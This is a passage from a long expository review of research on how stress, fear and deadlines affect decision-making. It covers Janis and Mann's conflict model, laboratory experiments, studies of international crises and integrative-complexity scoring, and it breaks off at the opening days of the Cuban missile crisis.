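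Einhorn and Hogarth objected that this account leads to an endless series of decisions. If careful calculation takes effort, so does carefully calculating which method to use, and people would first have to decide whether that was worthwhile, and so on. The objection is weaker if people choose methods by habit, like a doctor who has learned when to run every test and when to act at once.

Both accounts predict that people search less when little is at stake and consider fewer options when they think time is short. They differ about high stakes. Beach and Mitchell would expect people to put more effort into more important decisions. In experiments by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach, students generally chose more analytical methods when a decision was important or irreversible, or when they would have to answer for it. Janis and Mann can accept this for moderate stress, but they predict the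 opposite once the threat is severe and time seems short. If the prime minister has only an hour, they would expect her to use it less well when she fears war than when she fears a bad headline.

Janis and Mann also predict that fear can make people waste the time they have. A rational person with an hour to make an important decision should use most of it, but a hypervigilant person may seize on an answer after ten minutes. Someone with a month may still avoid deciding if every option looks hopeless. A shortage of time cannot explain either case. To distinguish the effects of fear from those of time pressure, researchers must vary fear while holding the deadline constant, or remove the deadline altogether, as Giora Keinan did in an experiment in which people were threatened with electric shocks.

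### Early evidence for the model

Central to Janis and Mann's explanation is the claim that having to decide causes stress. They drew this conclusion from an experiment with a colleague, in which they recorded students' heart rates as the students chose between a foul taste and a loud noise. Heart rate was highest when the students announced their choice and fell when they learned that they would escape both. Tait replies that the students may have dreaded the taste or the noise rather than the decision.

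Other evidence came from historical cases, such as Admiral Kimmel's failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Janis and Mann interpreted as defensive avoidance. Interpreting such cases carries the same risk of hindsight bias as interpreting the July 1914 crisis. Janis and Mann acknowledged that none of the existing studies was meant as a definitive test.

When Mount St. Helens threatened to erupt, Perry, Lindell and Green interviewed 230 people living at three distances from the volcano. They expected people who lived nearer to see more danger and therefore cope differently. But people at all three distances saw similar danger, so the comparison could not test the hypothesis. The researchers still counted the result in the model's favor because everyone seemed worried and seemed to be looking for information. Tait notes that looking for information is only one part of vigilance.

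### Tait's survey of executives

Tait tested the model on real business decisions. In the autumn of 1984 she sent questionnaires to executives of about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan, and 438 replied. Of these, 263 had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. Executives rated the stress and time pressure they had felt, and the risk and importance of the decision. They also answered four questions about how carefully they had made it. If the model was right, those under moderate stress should have been the most careful.

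The table gives the averages for the 175 executives in her main comparison. The last two rows use scales from one to five.

| Measure of vigilance | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative sites considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Location factors researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
| How often they estimated risks and costs | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| How many options they reexamined | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

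Only the number of sites gave any statistical support to the expected curve, and that support was weak, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about eight times in a hundred. The drop from moderate to high stress was three quarters of a site, which is small when individual answers typically varied by more than two sites. The number of factors researched followed the same curve, but the answers varied too much to distinguish the differences from chance. Contrary to the prediction, the other two measures kept rising with stress, as executives estimated risks more often and reexamined more options.

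Vigilance did not bring much benefit either. Executives who had decided more carefully were no more satisfied with the result. Those who had researched more factors compared Michigan with other states somewhat more accurately, judging by published figures. But Tait ran 24 significance tests and counted results that chance would produce one time in ten, so two or three of her five positive findings could be due to chance.

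Tait concluded that her survey gave the model "very limited support". The survey is better evidence against applying the model to ordinary business than against applying it to a military crisis. Janis and Mann expected the same patterns in routine executive decisions, provided that the executive could see at least one mildly worrying consequence. The management scholar Ramon Aldag objected in 1980 that most of their solid evidence came from far more frightening situations, such as major surgery or escape from a fire. Tait's results are consistent with his objection. On a stress scale from 4 to 20, her high-stress group began at 14, and only seven of the 216 executives with a score reached 18 or more, so few of them can have been close to panic.

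Tait relied on people's memories of how they had felt and behaved up to five years earlier. She also questioned only one executive in each company, though several people may have shared the decision. It is unclear whether stress led executives to consider fewer sites or whether they were stressed because they could find so few suitable ones.

Her design also could not separate Janis and Mann's account from the simpler one. She counted time pressure as part of stress, so an executive who was hurried looked the same as one who was frightened. She had also asked executives how confident they had been at the outset that they would find the best solution, which is close to the model's third question. Their answers were almost unrelated to the other measures of stress, so she dropped the item. This made the scale more consistent, but it removed her measure of the belief that is supposed to distinguish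 defensive avoidance from the other patterns.

A better survey might not solve the problem. Janis and Mann's chart lists nearly the same failings for all four defective patterns, and Tait doubted that anyone could tell the patterns apart by behavior. Experimenters cannot ethically create extreme fear, and people who deceive themselves about a decision cannot reliably report how they made it. Tait feared that this left only case studies, which hindsight can distort. Records made during a crisis could still help if they show what leaders believed, before the outcome was known, about their options and how much time they had.

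### When a quick scan works

In *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997), Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas questioned a different part of the model, the assumption that hypervigilance is always a defect. On many real tasks, information is ambiguous and soon out of date, and a person who reviews every option systematically will fall behind events. In their experiment, people who used a hypervigilant procedure on such a task did better than people who used a vigilant one.

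In their experiment, Johnston and colleagues called people's decision-making "hypervigilant" if they scanned selectively, considered few options and chose without reviewing their choice. Janis and Mann used the term for people who do this because they panic. A person can follow the same procedure calmly, so the experiment is not evidence that panic improves judgment. It does show that researchers cannot call a decision bad just because someone searched briefly and took the first acceptable option.

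In the example, a grid controller deciding which lines to disconnect might do best with a quick scan, because she knows the system, has seen similar faults and can soon tell whether each step has worked. The prime minister has probably never had to decide whether to attack another country's grid. She will not learn quickly whether she was right, and she may not be able to undo a mistake.

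## Do stress and deadlines narrow the search for options in experiments?

A short search is a fault only if it misses an important option. In a real crisis, nobody can list every option the leaders might have found, so historians struggle to tell a narrow search from an efficient one. Experimenters write the options themselves and can record which ones people look at. They can also frighten people without putting them under time pressure.

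### Fear without a deadline

Giora Keinan's 1987 experiment comes close to isolating fear. He gave 101 students, 59 women and 42 men aged 20 to 40, a series of multiple-choice analogies on a computer, with no time limit. A typical item might be "Glove is to hand as what is to foot?" Students called up the possible answers one at a time, so Keinan could see which ones they looked at before choosing, and in what order.

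One group of students expected electric shocks that they could avoid by doing well, a second expected shocks however they performed, and a third faced no threat. Both threatened groups answered before seeing all the alternatives more often than the unthreatened group did, and they jumped among the alternatives instead of working through them systematically. Whether they thought they could control the shocks made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives was related to how often they answered correctly.

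A shortage of time cannot explain these results. Beach and Mitchell, who thought people trade accuracy against effort, might reply that frightened students had good reason to hurry, because finishing would end the threat. That could explain the behavior of students who expected shocks regardless of their answers. It is less convincing for those who believed that good answers would protect them, because they had reason to search more carefully than anyone. On this point the experiment supports Janis and Mann's prediction that fear can make people waste the time they have.

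Psychologists at the University of Basel reached a similar conclusion with a different task in *Probabilistic Inferences Under Emotional Stress*. People under stress looked at less information before judging which outcome was likely. The researchers left open when searching less might still lead to good decisions.

### How large the effects of stress are

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental abilities people use to plan and to control their attention and actions. For each experiment, the researchers calculated an effect size, g, which is roughly the average score under stress minus the average score without it, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative g means stress worsened performance.

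| Ability | Example of a test | Effect of stress (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Say whether each letter matches the one heard three letters earlier | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that changes during the task | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Ignoring distractions | Attend to one feature of an item and disregard another | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
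| Holding back a habitual response | Stop a practiced key press on a signal | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a g of −0.30 puts the average stressed person at about the 38th percentile of unstressed people. That is a noticeable loss, but many stressed people would still outperform many calm ones. Stress also improved people's ability to stop an automatic action, which could help a leader who is about to act on reflex.

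The flexibility result is the most relevant to cognitive rigidity, but it rests on only six experiments with 280 participants, and other findings complicate it. Shields, Trainor and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress impairs cognitive flexibility in men, not women*, found the impairment only in men. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reported a brief improvement in a closely related skill. Card sorting also bears only a loose resemblance to foreign policy. A person who sorts by the old rule soon learns of the mistake and has no attachment to the rule, whereas a minister who has argued for years that a neighbor is hostile has a reputation to defend.

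Laboratory stress is usually mild, but Shields and colleagues could compare different levels of it by grading each experiment from 0 (watching an unpleasant video) to 4 (an hour as a mock prisoner of war). For each step up the scale, the impairment of working memory grew by about 0.13. The effect on flexibility also grew, but that estimate is unreliable because there were so few experiments. Stress also impaired working memory more when people had a lot to keep in mind (−0.30) than when they had little (−0.05). The harm showed no sign of disappearing as the stress got worse, although these results don't establish what happens to someone who fears a nuclear attack.

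Evidence on actual choices is more mixed. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled experiments on decisions under uncertainty and found a small overall effect (a standardized difference of 0.17), with stressed people taking more risks and choosing worse. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, the effect was significant only in tasks where taking more risks was a losing strategy. Starcke and Brand offered two explanations. Stress may draw people toward large, immediate rewards, or it may weaken executive control so that they choose without considering every option. The behavior of Keinan's students fits the second explanation, but either could lead to a losing bet in a gambling task.

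George listed less attention to long-term consequences among the effects of stress. Experimenters test something close to this by offering people a choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 such studies. The average shift was 0.18 toward the sooner sum, with an interval from 0.57 in that direction to 0.20 in the other, so the true shift could easily be zero. Their results also varied more than chance would explain. Shields (2016) reported that acute stress improved people's scores on a test of everyday decision-making competence. The evidence that stress shortens search is therefore better than the evidence that it makes people shortsighted or generally bad at deciding.

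### Stress and the clock together

Deadlines are stressful, so experimenters who impose one usually change both the time available and the level of stress. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions using a search engine. When the researchers reduced the time pressure from high to low, participants reported 42% less stress and 46% more confidence in their answers.

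Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, raised stress separately and then examined what happened when time ran out. Their 42 participants, mostly students, visited the laboratory twice. On one visit they gave a speech applying for their dream job to two unsmiling observers, then counted down aloud from 2047 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. On the other visit they talked about their hobbies and counted up from zero in steps of 15, with nobody watching.

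After each of these sessions they solved 72 packing problems with objectively right answers. Each problem listed eight items with weights and values, and the participant had to say whether some combination met a minimum value without exceeding a maximum weight. Formally, the question is whether any set S of items satisfies

Σ(i in S) wᵢ ≤ c and Σ(i in S) vᵢ ≥ p,

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the weight and value of item i, c is the weight limit and p is the target value. Eight items allow 256 combinations, and participants had at most 40 seconds. In one problem, the limit was 80 kilograms and the target $158. The answer is yes, because five of the items weigh 75 kilograms and are worth $165. This counts as a hard problem because the best possible packing beats the target by only $7.

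The researchers focused on the 27 participants whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol had clearly risen. Among them, an increase of one standard deviation in cortisol was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point drop in accuracy. On problems where people had used all 40 seconds, accuracy was 5.7 points lower in the stress session. On the rest, the difference was about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

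Participants who were both stressed and out of time also answered "no" more often, as if they had given up on finding a working combination. This did little harm when no solution existed, but when one did, accuracy fell from 83% to 57% (Doroc, 2026, *Stressed and rushed?*). Some of this drop is due to running out of time, which was associated with an average loss of 13.6 points. Even so, the increase in "no" answers resembles the belief that there is no better option to find, which Janis and Mann saw as underlying defensive avoidance.

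The team had not planned or preregistered this analysis, and had not assigned participants to run out of time. People run out of time on problems they find difficult, so the worst results may partly reflect difficulty. However, stressed participants ran out of time on much the same kinds of problem as before. Doroc says a follow-up to replicate the findings is under way. A tentative eye-tracking result also differs from Keinan's. Under stress and time pressure, people looked at more of the items but for less time each, so their search became shallower but not narrower.

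### How people adapt to a deadline

*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews the main ways people adapt to time pressure. They do the same work faster, and they filter information, attending to what seems important and ignoring the rest. They may also switch to a simpler rule for choosing.

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson explained in 1988 why a rule that ignores most of the information can work better under a deadline than a thorough rule that nobody has time to finish. Suppose a government wants to judge four options on four points, such as cost, risk, speed and the reaction of allies. A full comparison requires 16 pieces of information. If officials examine one option at a time and the deadline arrives after eight pieces, they have all the information on two options and none on the other two. If they had first checked all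 four options on the most important point, they could have used the other four pieces to compare the leading candidates further.

Payne and colleagues compared such rules in computer simulations and then gave people gambles to choose among. With 25 seconds for each choice, people mostly sped up and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also began comparing the gambles on one feature at a time. This was a sensible way to adapt to a lack of time, but a historian who saw only the brief search might mistake it for a sign of panic.

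How well filtering works depends on how well a person judges what is important. In a 1974 experiment by Peter Wright, people under time pressure considered fewer features of the options and gave more weight to the bad features. Maule and Summers note that hurried people in other experiments concentrated on the good features instead. They attribute the difference to which kind of information mattered more in each task.

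Results on framing also conflict. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Ola Svenson and Lehman Benson found in 1993 that time pressure weakened the effect, while *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reported that it strengthened the effect. Eye-tracking in that study showed that hurried participants searched less overall and looked more at information that matched the description they had been given. A leader with little time may therefore depend heavily on how an adviser words the choice, but the laboratory results conflict too much to predict when.

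Maule and Summers also asked 220 experienced managers, with an average age of 47, to describe a recent decision made under time pressure. The managers reported six ways of adapting. Some felt the deadline had made the decision worse, while others found it a useful challenge. Time pressure could bring positive as well as negative feelings. These are recollections without a comparison group, so they cannot show that any way of adapting worked, but they suggest that experienced people vary their methods, as students do.

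### First impressions

A deadline can also make people hold on to what they already think. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund tested this in 1983 with three judgments. In one, people read favorable and unfavorable information about a job candidate, in either order, and then assessed the candidate. Time pressure increased the influence of whatever they read first. Hurried people also relied more on ethnic stereotypes when grading an essay, and their numerical estimates stayed closer to the number they started from.

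Kruglanski and Freund called this "freezing". It looks like the cognitive rigidity that George attributed to stress, but their participants were in no danger. They had read the contrary information but gave it less weight. In a crisis the first report is often the least reliable, so a government that must respond quickly risks judging later reports by an early mistake. The effects were weaker when participants expected other people to evaluate their judgments, which suggests that a hurried person can still revise a first impression if given a good enough reason to try.

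Stress can strengthen or weaken people's tendency to stick with a first guess, depending on whether they feel able to cope. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes challenge, in which people believe they have the resources to meet a demanding situation, from threat, in which they believe they do not. The researchers randomly gave participants encouraging or discouraging feedback to produce one state or the other. Challenged participants moved further from their initial guesses on an estimation task than threatened participants. Two leaders with equally fast heartbeats might therefore differ in how readily they revise a first guess, so measuring arousal alone will not predict who becomes rigid.

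### Threat and rigidity in organizations

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton extended the argument from individuals to groups and organizations. They proposed that a threat restricts an organization's information, because people attend to fewer sources and interpret what they hear in familiar terms. They also proposed that a threat tightens control, as senior people take over decisions and everyone else falls back on rules. In their account, both changes make the organization more likely to repeat what it does best.

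Staw and colleagues thought this rigidity could help when a threat is familiar, because a well-practiced response under central direction may be what the organization needs. A coast guard facing its tenth winter storm, for example, should probably do what it did in the other nine. Rigidity is harmful when conditions have changed, because the organization then repeats an old response with more discipline and less information than before. Under this thesis, researchers therefore need to find out how new a threat is before they call a rigid response a mistake.

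Later tests support the thesis's claim that threat restricts the use of information more strongly than its claim that threat concentrates control. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985) ran a business simulation with groups of management students. Threatened groups used less information, as the thesis predicts, but control did not become more concentrated. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1991) found that stress made both senior and junior team members more willing to take information from each other, although tighter control should have made the senior members listen less.

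Temporary student groups are a weak test of a theory about organizations. Students do not risk their careers by disagreeing with a teammate, and they have no departments to defend. Officials have both concerns, so their superiors may well centralize decisions even if student groups do not. George's observation that departments under outside pressure often search more widely is another reason to doubt the theory. Staw and colleagues gave a plausible account of how an organization can become rigid, but the evidence does not justify treating rigidity as the normal response to danger.

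### Experts who consider one option

All this research assumes that a good decision-maker looks at several options. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people decide at work, began to doubt this when he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s. The researchers had expected commanders short of time to compare two options instead of many, but the commanders usually said they had considered only one.

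Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, in which a commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type. He then knows what to look for, what should happen next and what usually works. He imagines carrying out the usual response in this building and gives the order if he foresees no problem. Otherwise he adjusts the plan, and if he cannot fix it, he turns to the next response that comes to mind. He stops at the first workable plan and may never have two in mind at once.

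This commander fails Janis and Mann's first test of vigilance because he has not considered a wide range of options. Yet he has thought ahead about one plan, and he drew on his experience of many past fires to choose it. The model also includes a check against rigidity, because if the fire does not behave as he expected, he has reason to think he has misidentified its type. The interviews cannot establish how well this works, since commanders described their decisions afterward and may have forgotten options they briefly considered. The evidence from chess is firmer. Klein and colleagues found that the first moves skilled players thought of were generally good, according to independent ratings.

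In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, described two conditions for trusting such intuition. The same signs must tend to mean the same thing, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what they mean. Firefighting largely meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Klein and Kahneman warned that people may feel just as sure of an intuition when the conditions are missing.

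National crises meet these conditions poorly. The crises in Brecher's catalogue are spread over many decades and states, so one leader is likely to experience only a few. Feedback is slow and hard to interpret. If a government makes a threat and its rival backs down, nobody can be sure the threat was the reason. Unlike fires, rivals also learn from earlier encounters and may deliberately imitate a familiar pattern.

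Some crisis work does meet the conditions for reliable quick judgment. A radar operator sees thousands of ordinary tracks, and a naval captain practices collision avoidance until the response is automatic. Their quick judgments deserve more trust than a president's feeling that the current adversary is behaving like an earlier one. Exercises can give leaders some of the practice they lack, but the feedback comes from whoever wrote the scenario, so a leader may learn that person's habits instead of the adversary's.

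### What carries over to leaders

Heads of government are usually older than the participants in laboratory experiments, and this may matter. In pooled experiments on older adults, acute stress has no clear effect on executive functions and may slightly improve working memory. These estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason not to apply results from students directly to a seventy-year-old president.

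Participants' status seems to matter less than one might expect. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and reported in 2022 that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. In most of these experiments, though, people reacted to written information in a survey and were not frightened. Yates and colleagues mention Leon Mann's suggestion that someone who could lose a daughter by choosing the wrong medical treatment may decide in a fundamentally different way from someone who could lose fifty cents. If Mann is right, a harsher laboratory stressor will not make people decide as they would in a real crisis, because the difference lies in what the decision puts at risk.

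The tasks also differ. Keinan's students could see every alternative by pressing a key, and he measured whether they looked. A cabinet must often think of an option before anyone can examine it, and few of these experiments tested how stress affects people's ability to do that. Because stress reduces working memory and flexibility, it probably makes thinking of options harder too, but this is an inference.

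Staff can make up for several of the weaknesses that appear in the laboratory. A leader doesn't need to hold eight facts in mind if an aide has written them down, and a calm deputy can point out an option the leader has skipped. But aides work to the same deadline and may share the same fear. They also decide what reaches the leader. If they settle on three options in a hurried first hour, the leader can spend the rest of the day carefully studying those three without learning of a fourth. Most experimenters test people alone, so there is little evidence from this research on how often this happens.

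## Do leaders decide worse in real international crises?

An experimenter can frighten a student working alone, but can't put a head of government through the same crisis both frightened and calm. Researchers who study real crises therefore compare one crisis with another, or one stage of a crisis with the next. Some have rated how carefully governments made decisions and how well the crises turned out. Others have followed a single government as a threat grew and receded, or measured changes in how its leaders spoke and wrote. These researchers have not all reached the same conclusion.

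### Procedures and outcomes in 19 crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, such as a poor search for information. These symptoms are roughly failures to meet the criteria of vigilance. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital US interests and whether it had increased international conflict.

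Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both counts. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, Esser (1998) values the study because it tested the link between a poor process and a poor decision, which Janis had mostly supported with examples.

However, the finding is about procedure and only indirectly about stress. Herek and his co-authors compared well-run crises with badly run ones, not frightened presidents with calm ones or crises with ordinary business. Their correlation also has other possible explanations. A crisis with no good way out may produce both a confused debate and a bad result. Historians also look harder for blunders when a policy has failed, so coders who rely on their accounts will find more symptoms in the failures. Using separate experts to rate the outcomes does not remove this bias, because the historians already knew how each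 crisis ended.

Later studies looked for the causes of the defects. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) re-examined the same 19 crises and identified five conditions that preceded errors in handling information, including closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or of methodical procedures. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 newer cases, from 1975 to 1993, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to judge the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the quality of the outcomes. Features of the situation had very little effect on either the outcome or the handling of information.

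Studies of historical cases give little support to the view that the crisis itself causes poor decisions. In 1982, Janis added high stress from external threats to his list of causes of groupthink. But when Philip Tetlock and colleagues analyzed ten historical cases a decade later, they found, in Esser's summary, that faulty organization led groups to seek agreement too early, while a provocative situation had no clear influence. These studies may have missed an effect of stress, however, because nearly all their cases were grave decisions. If every group was under considerable stress, differences in stress could explain little of the difference between groups, even if stress had harmed them all.

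### The dispute over the best-documented case

Janis had long used the Cuban missile crisis as his model of a group that avoided groupthink. The early histories encouraged this view. According to Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, they portrayed a heroic president and his brother making the aggressive Soviets back down. In the 1980s scholars began to see better evidence, including transcripts of meetings of the ExComm, Kennedy's advisory group. Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* introduced these transcripts to other researchers.

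In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) then used the missile crisis to challenge the study of the 19 crises. He argued that the new evidence made the study's sources look incomplete, and that this cast doubt on its conclusions and its criteria for judging a decision-making process. The original team replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

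Changing the score of one crisis out of 19 would not by itself overturn a strong association, so Welch's challenge matters more for what it implies about the other 18. If the published accounts of the best-documented crisis gave a misleading picture of how its leaders deliberated, the accounts of less well-documented crises may be no better. And if those accounts make the deliberations of successful governments look better than they were, the errors will all strengthen the apparent link between good procedure and good results.

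The criteria are also hard to apply, even with a full transcript. A coder can see that a group mentioned six options but may not be able to tell whether anyone took four of them seriously. A tape can contain hesitation and repetition that a memoir would leave out, and it isn't clear whether these are signs of a poor process or a normal part of careful discussion.

### Governments followed through a crisis

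Brecher's International Crisis Behavior Project addressed stress more directly. Its case studies divide a crisis into an early period when leaders first sense a threat, a peak when they also expect war and think time is short, and a later period when the danger eases. For each period, the researchers examine how leaders sought information, whom they consulted and how they weighed alternatives. If acute stress impairs judgment, leaders should perform worst at the peak.

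George reviewed four books on crises and wrote that, in important respects, the quality of decision-making had often improved, or had remained at a high or acceptable level. One, by Brecher and Benjamin Geist, tested 23 hypotheses against what Israel's leaders had perceived and done in 1967 and 1973. The others covered the American response to the Berlin blockade (Avi Shlaim), American decisions in three Middle Eastern crises (Alan Dowty), and the Soviet decision to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968 (Karen Dawisha).

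Janice Stein and Raymond Tanter examined one of the same cases in detail, Israel's decisions before the 1967 war, but judged their quality to be rather mixed. The disagreement may be partly about standards. A cabinet can improve on its own earlier performance by consulting more people and requesting more intelligence as war approaches, and still fall short of what a demanding critic would expect.

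George objected, however, that it was hard to distinguish moderate from acute stress in these studies. That leaves two possible explanations for the favorable results. Acute stress may do less harm than laboratory studies suggest, at least to experienced leaders with staffs. Or these leaders may have felt only moderate stress, under which the inverted U predicts good performance.

The length of these crises makes the second explanation more plausible. The Berlin blockade lasted almost eleven months, and the airlift gave Truman's government a way to avoid both retreating and shooting. The Soviet leadership argued over Czechoslovakia for much of 1968. Even the Israeli government in 1967 had about three weeks between Egypt's move into Sinai and its own attack. These leaders had time to recover from the first shock, which George thought important, so their record is poor evidence of how leaders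 decide when they have only a few hours.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows that leaders can also judge badly when they feel little stress. Its most serious mistake came before its leaders felt much threat, when they accepted an intelligence assessment that Egypt was unlikely to attack. Janis and Mann would call this unconflicted adherence, which means staying on the current course because it seems to carry little risk. Slightly more fear in September might have improved the leaders' judgment.

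### Scoring the complexity of thought

A third group of researchers looked for signs of stress in leaders' own words. They scored texts for integrative complexity, which is how many perspectives a text recognizes and how far it connects them. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003) explain in *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* that coders rate the structure of a passage and ignore its content, so two people with the same extreme opinion can score very differently.

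The scale runs from 1 to 7, with even numbers for passages that only hint at the next level. The examples below are invented and concern a government whose rival has placed missiles near its border.

| Score | What the passage contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One way of seeing the matter, without qualification | "They broke their word, and only force will move them." |
| 3 | At least two legitimate perspectives, unconnected | "They broke their word. On the other hand, they have real reason to fear our new base." |
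| 5 | A connection or trade-off between the perspectives | "Their fear of the base is why the missiles are there, so giving up one might remove the other." |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how several such connections work together | "Each side's precautions look like threats to the other. Bases, patrols and alerts all feed this, so a deal on missiles will last only if it also limits the rest." |

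Coders cannot score a passage by counting words, because a phrase such as "on the other hand" may suggest a 3 but does not justify one if the writer goes on to dismiss the other view. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, describes how researchers guard against bias. They choose paragraphs at random, remove names and dates as far as possible, and shuffle the order, so that a coder should not know whether a passage comes from the week before a war. Coders qualify by closely matching an expert's scores on a test set, and a second coder rescores between a tenth and a fifth of the material. A leader's score for each period is the average score of at least five paragraphs.

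Leaders may not have written their own speeches, but Suedfeld and colleagues argue that leaders usually edit important statements or choose writers who think as they do. Official translations have not scored differently from the originals in the European languages researchers have checked.

### Crises that ended in war

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises for integrative complexity. Two of the crises led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. Three ended peacefully, namely the Berlin blockade, the Cuban missile crisis and the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany challenged France over Morocco. Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that ended in war. It fell as the 1914 crisis neared its climax and rose as the Cuban missile crisis neared its climax in 1962.

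Five crises are a very small sample, and two of them had already shaped the theory, but the pattern has also appeared elsewhere. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (1977) examined speeches about the Middle East at the UN General Assembly from twenty years between 1947 and 1976. Except for the Soviet Union's, the speeches became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. Suedfeld reports that in 2008 the integrative complexity of Georgian president Mikheil Saakashvili closely followed the rise and fall of tension with Russia.

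During the American Civil War, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's scores fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army lost men and supplies. Suedfeld and colleagues attribute such declines to severe and prolonged stress. In their model, people facing a problem with no simple answer first think about it in a more complex way because they are searching for a solution. If the problem persists and exhausts them, complexity drops and they look for a simple way out, such as an attack.

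Like the inverted U, this model can fit almost any result unless someone specifies in advance how long a leader takes to become exhausted.

### Does simpler language lead to war?

The complexity of leaders' statements falls before the fighting starts, which may mean that simpler thinking contributes to war. But the decision to fight may instead cause the simpler language, because a leader who has already made that decision no longer needs to weigh the other side's point of view.

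Surprise attacks fit this explanation well. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, suggested that a drop in an opposing government's complexity might help predict one. Complexity fell beforehand in the attacker, which had made its decision, but not in the victim, which knew nothing about it. The complexity of Canadian prime ministers also fell when they adopted decisive, one-sided solutions to domestic controversies.

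However, an attacker is probably under more stress than an unsuspecting victim, so stress could also explain this evidence. Lee's case counts against the idea that any firm decision simplifies thought, because the complexity of his thinking rose to a new high immediately after he decided to surrender and stayed there for the rest of his life. Perhaps the effect depends on whether a decision commits a leader to a struggle or releases him from one.

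Tetlock raised another possibility, that leaders simplify their language on purpose to show an opponent that they will not yield. If so, their public statements should become simpler while their private papers do not change. Two studies found this difference between public and private documents, and three did not. Suedfeld and colleagues also point out that a government planning a surprise attack would do better to sound thoughtful and open to compromise, yet such governments have used simpler language. They concede that nobody can settle the question without knowing what impression a leader wanted to make.

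Some of the evidence comes from people who were not trying to impress an opponent. Students exposed to stressful noise wrote less complex passages, and other students' complexity fell as an examination approached. In periods of acute social stress, even novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association wrote more simply, including about subjects unrelated to the crisis. So stress can lower complexity, but these findings do not show whether it did so in a particular cabinet.

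Larger samples give more mixed results. In a 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison scored texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the nineteenth century onward. Lower complexity went with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths. The results on who started the violence, which could have given the most direct support for the claim that simple thinking leads to war, were not statistically significant.

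*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023) summarizes earlier work by Morrison, who found that leaders' language was less complex in crises that had begun with violence, but more complex when their country faced a threat of grave damage or to its existence. Simpler language went with more extreme responses, but the relationship was no longer significant once he controlled for violent triggers and the gravity of the threat. An attack may therefore produce both simple language and a violent reply, without either causing the other.

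The finding about grave threats is hard to reconcile with the claim that danger narrows thought. It might reflect the first stage of Suedfeld's model, before exhaustion sets in. It might also come from Morrison's computer scoring. Suedfeld wrote in 2010 that several attempts by experts to automate the method had failed, so results from a newer program need to be checked against human coders.

Even a real drop in the complexity of a leader's thinking does not prove that the leader is deciding badly. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain's thinking was more complex than Hitler's, yet Hitler outmaneuvered him. Winston Churchill's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s was simple and largely right. A sudden drop in a rival's complexity is best treated as a warning that the rival may have stopped looking for a compromise.

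### Six days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis appears in all this research, and its records are detailed enough to show a group changing its mind. On the morning of October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that a reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret from the Soviet government and the public until he addressed the nation on the evening of October 22, which gave his advisers six days to argue in private.

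McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that nobody had thought it necessary in September to consider what to do if Moscow ignored American warnings. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he said the president had to begin on October 16 "almost from a standing start". The armed forces did have plans for air strikes and an invasion, which may help explain why the first discussions centered on those options.

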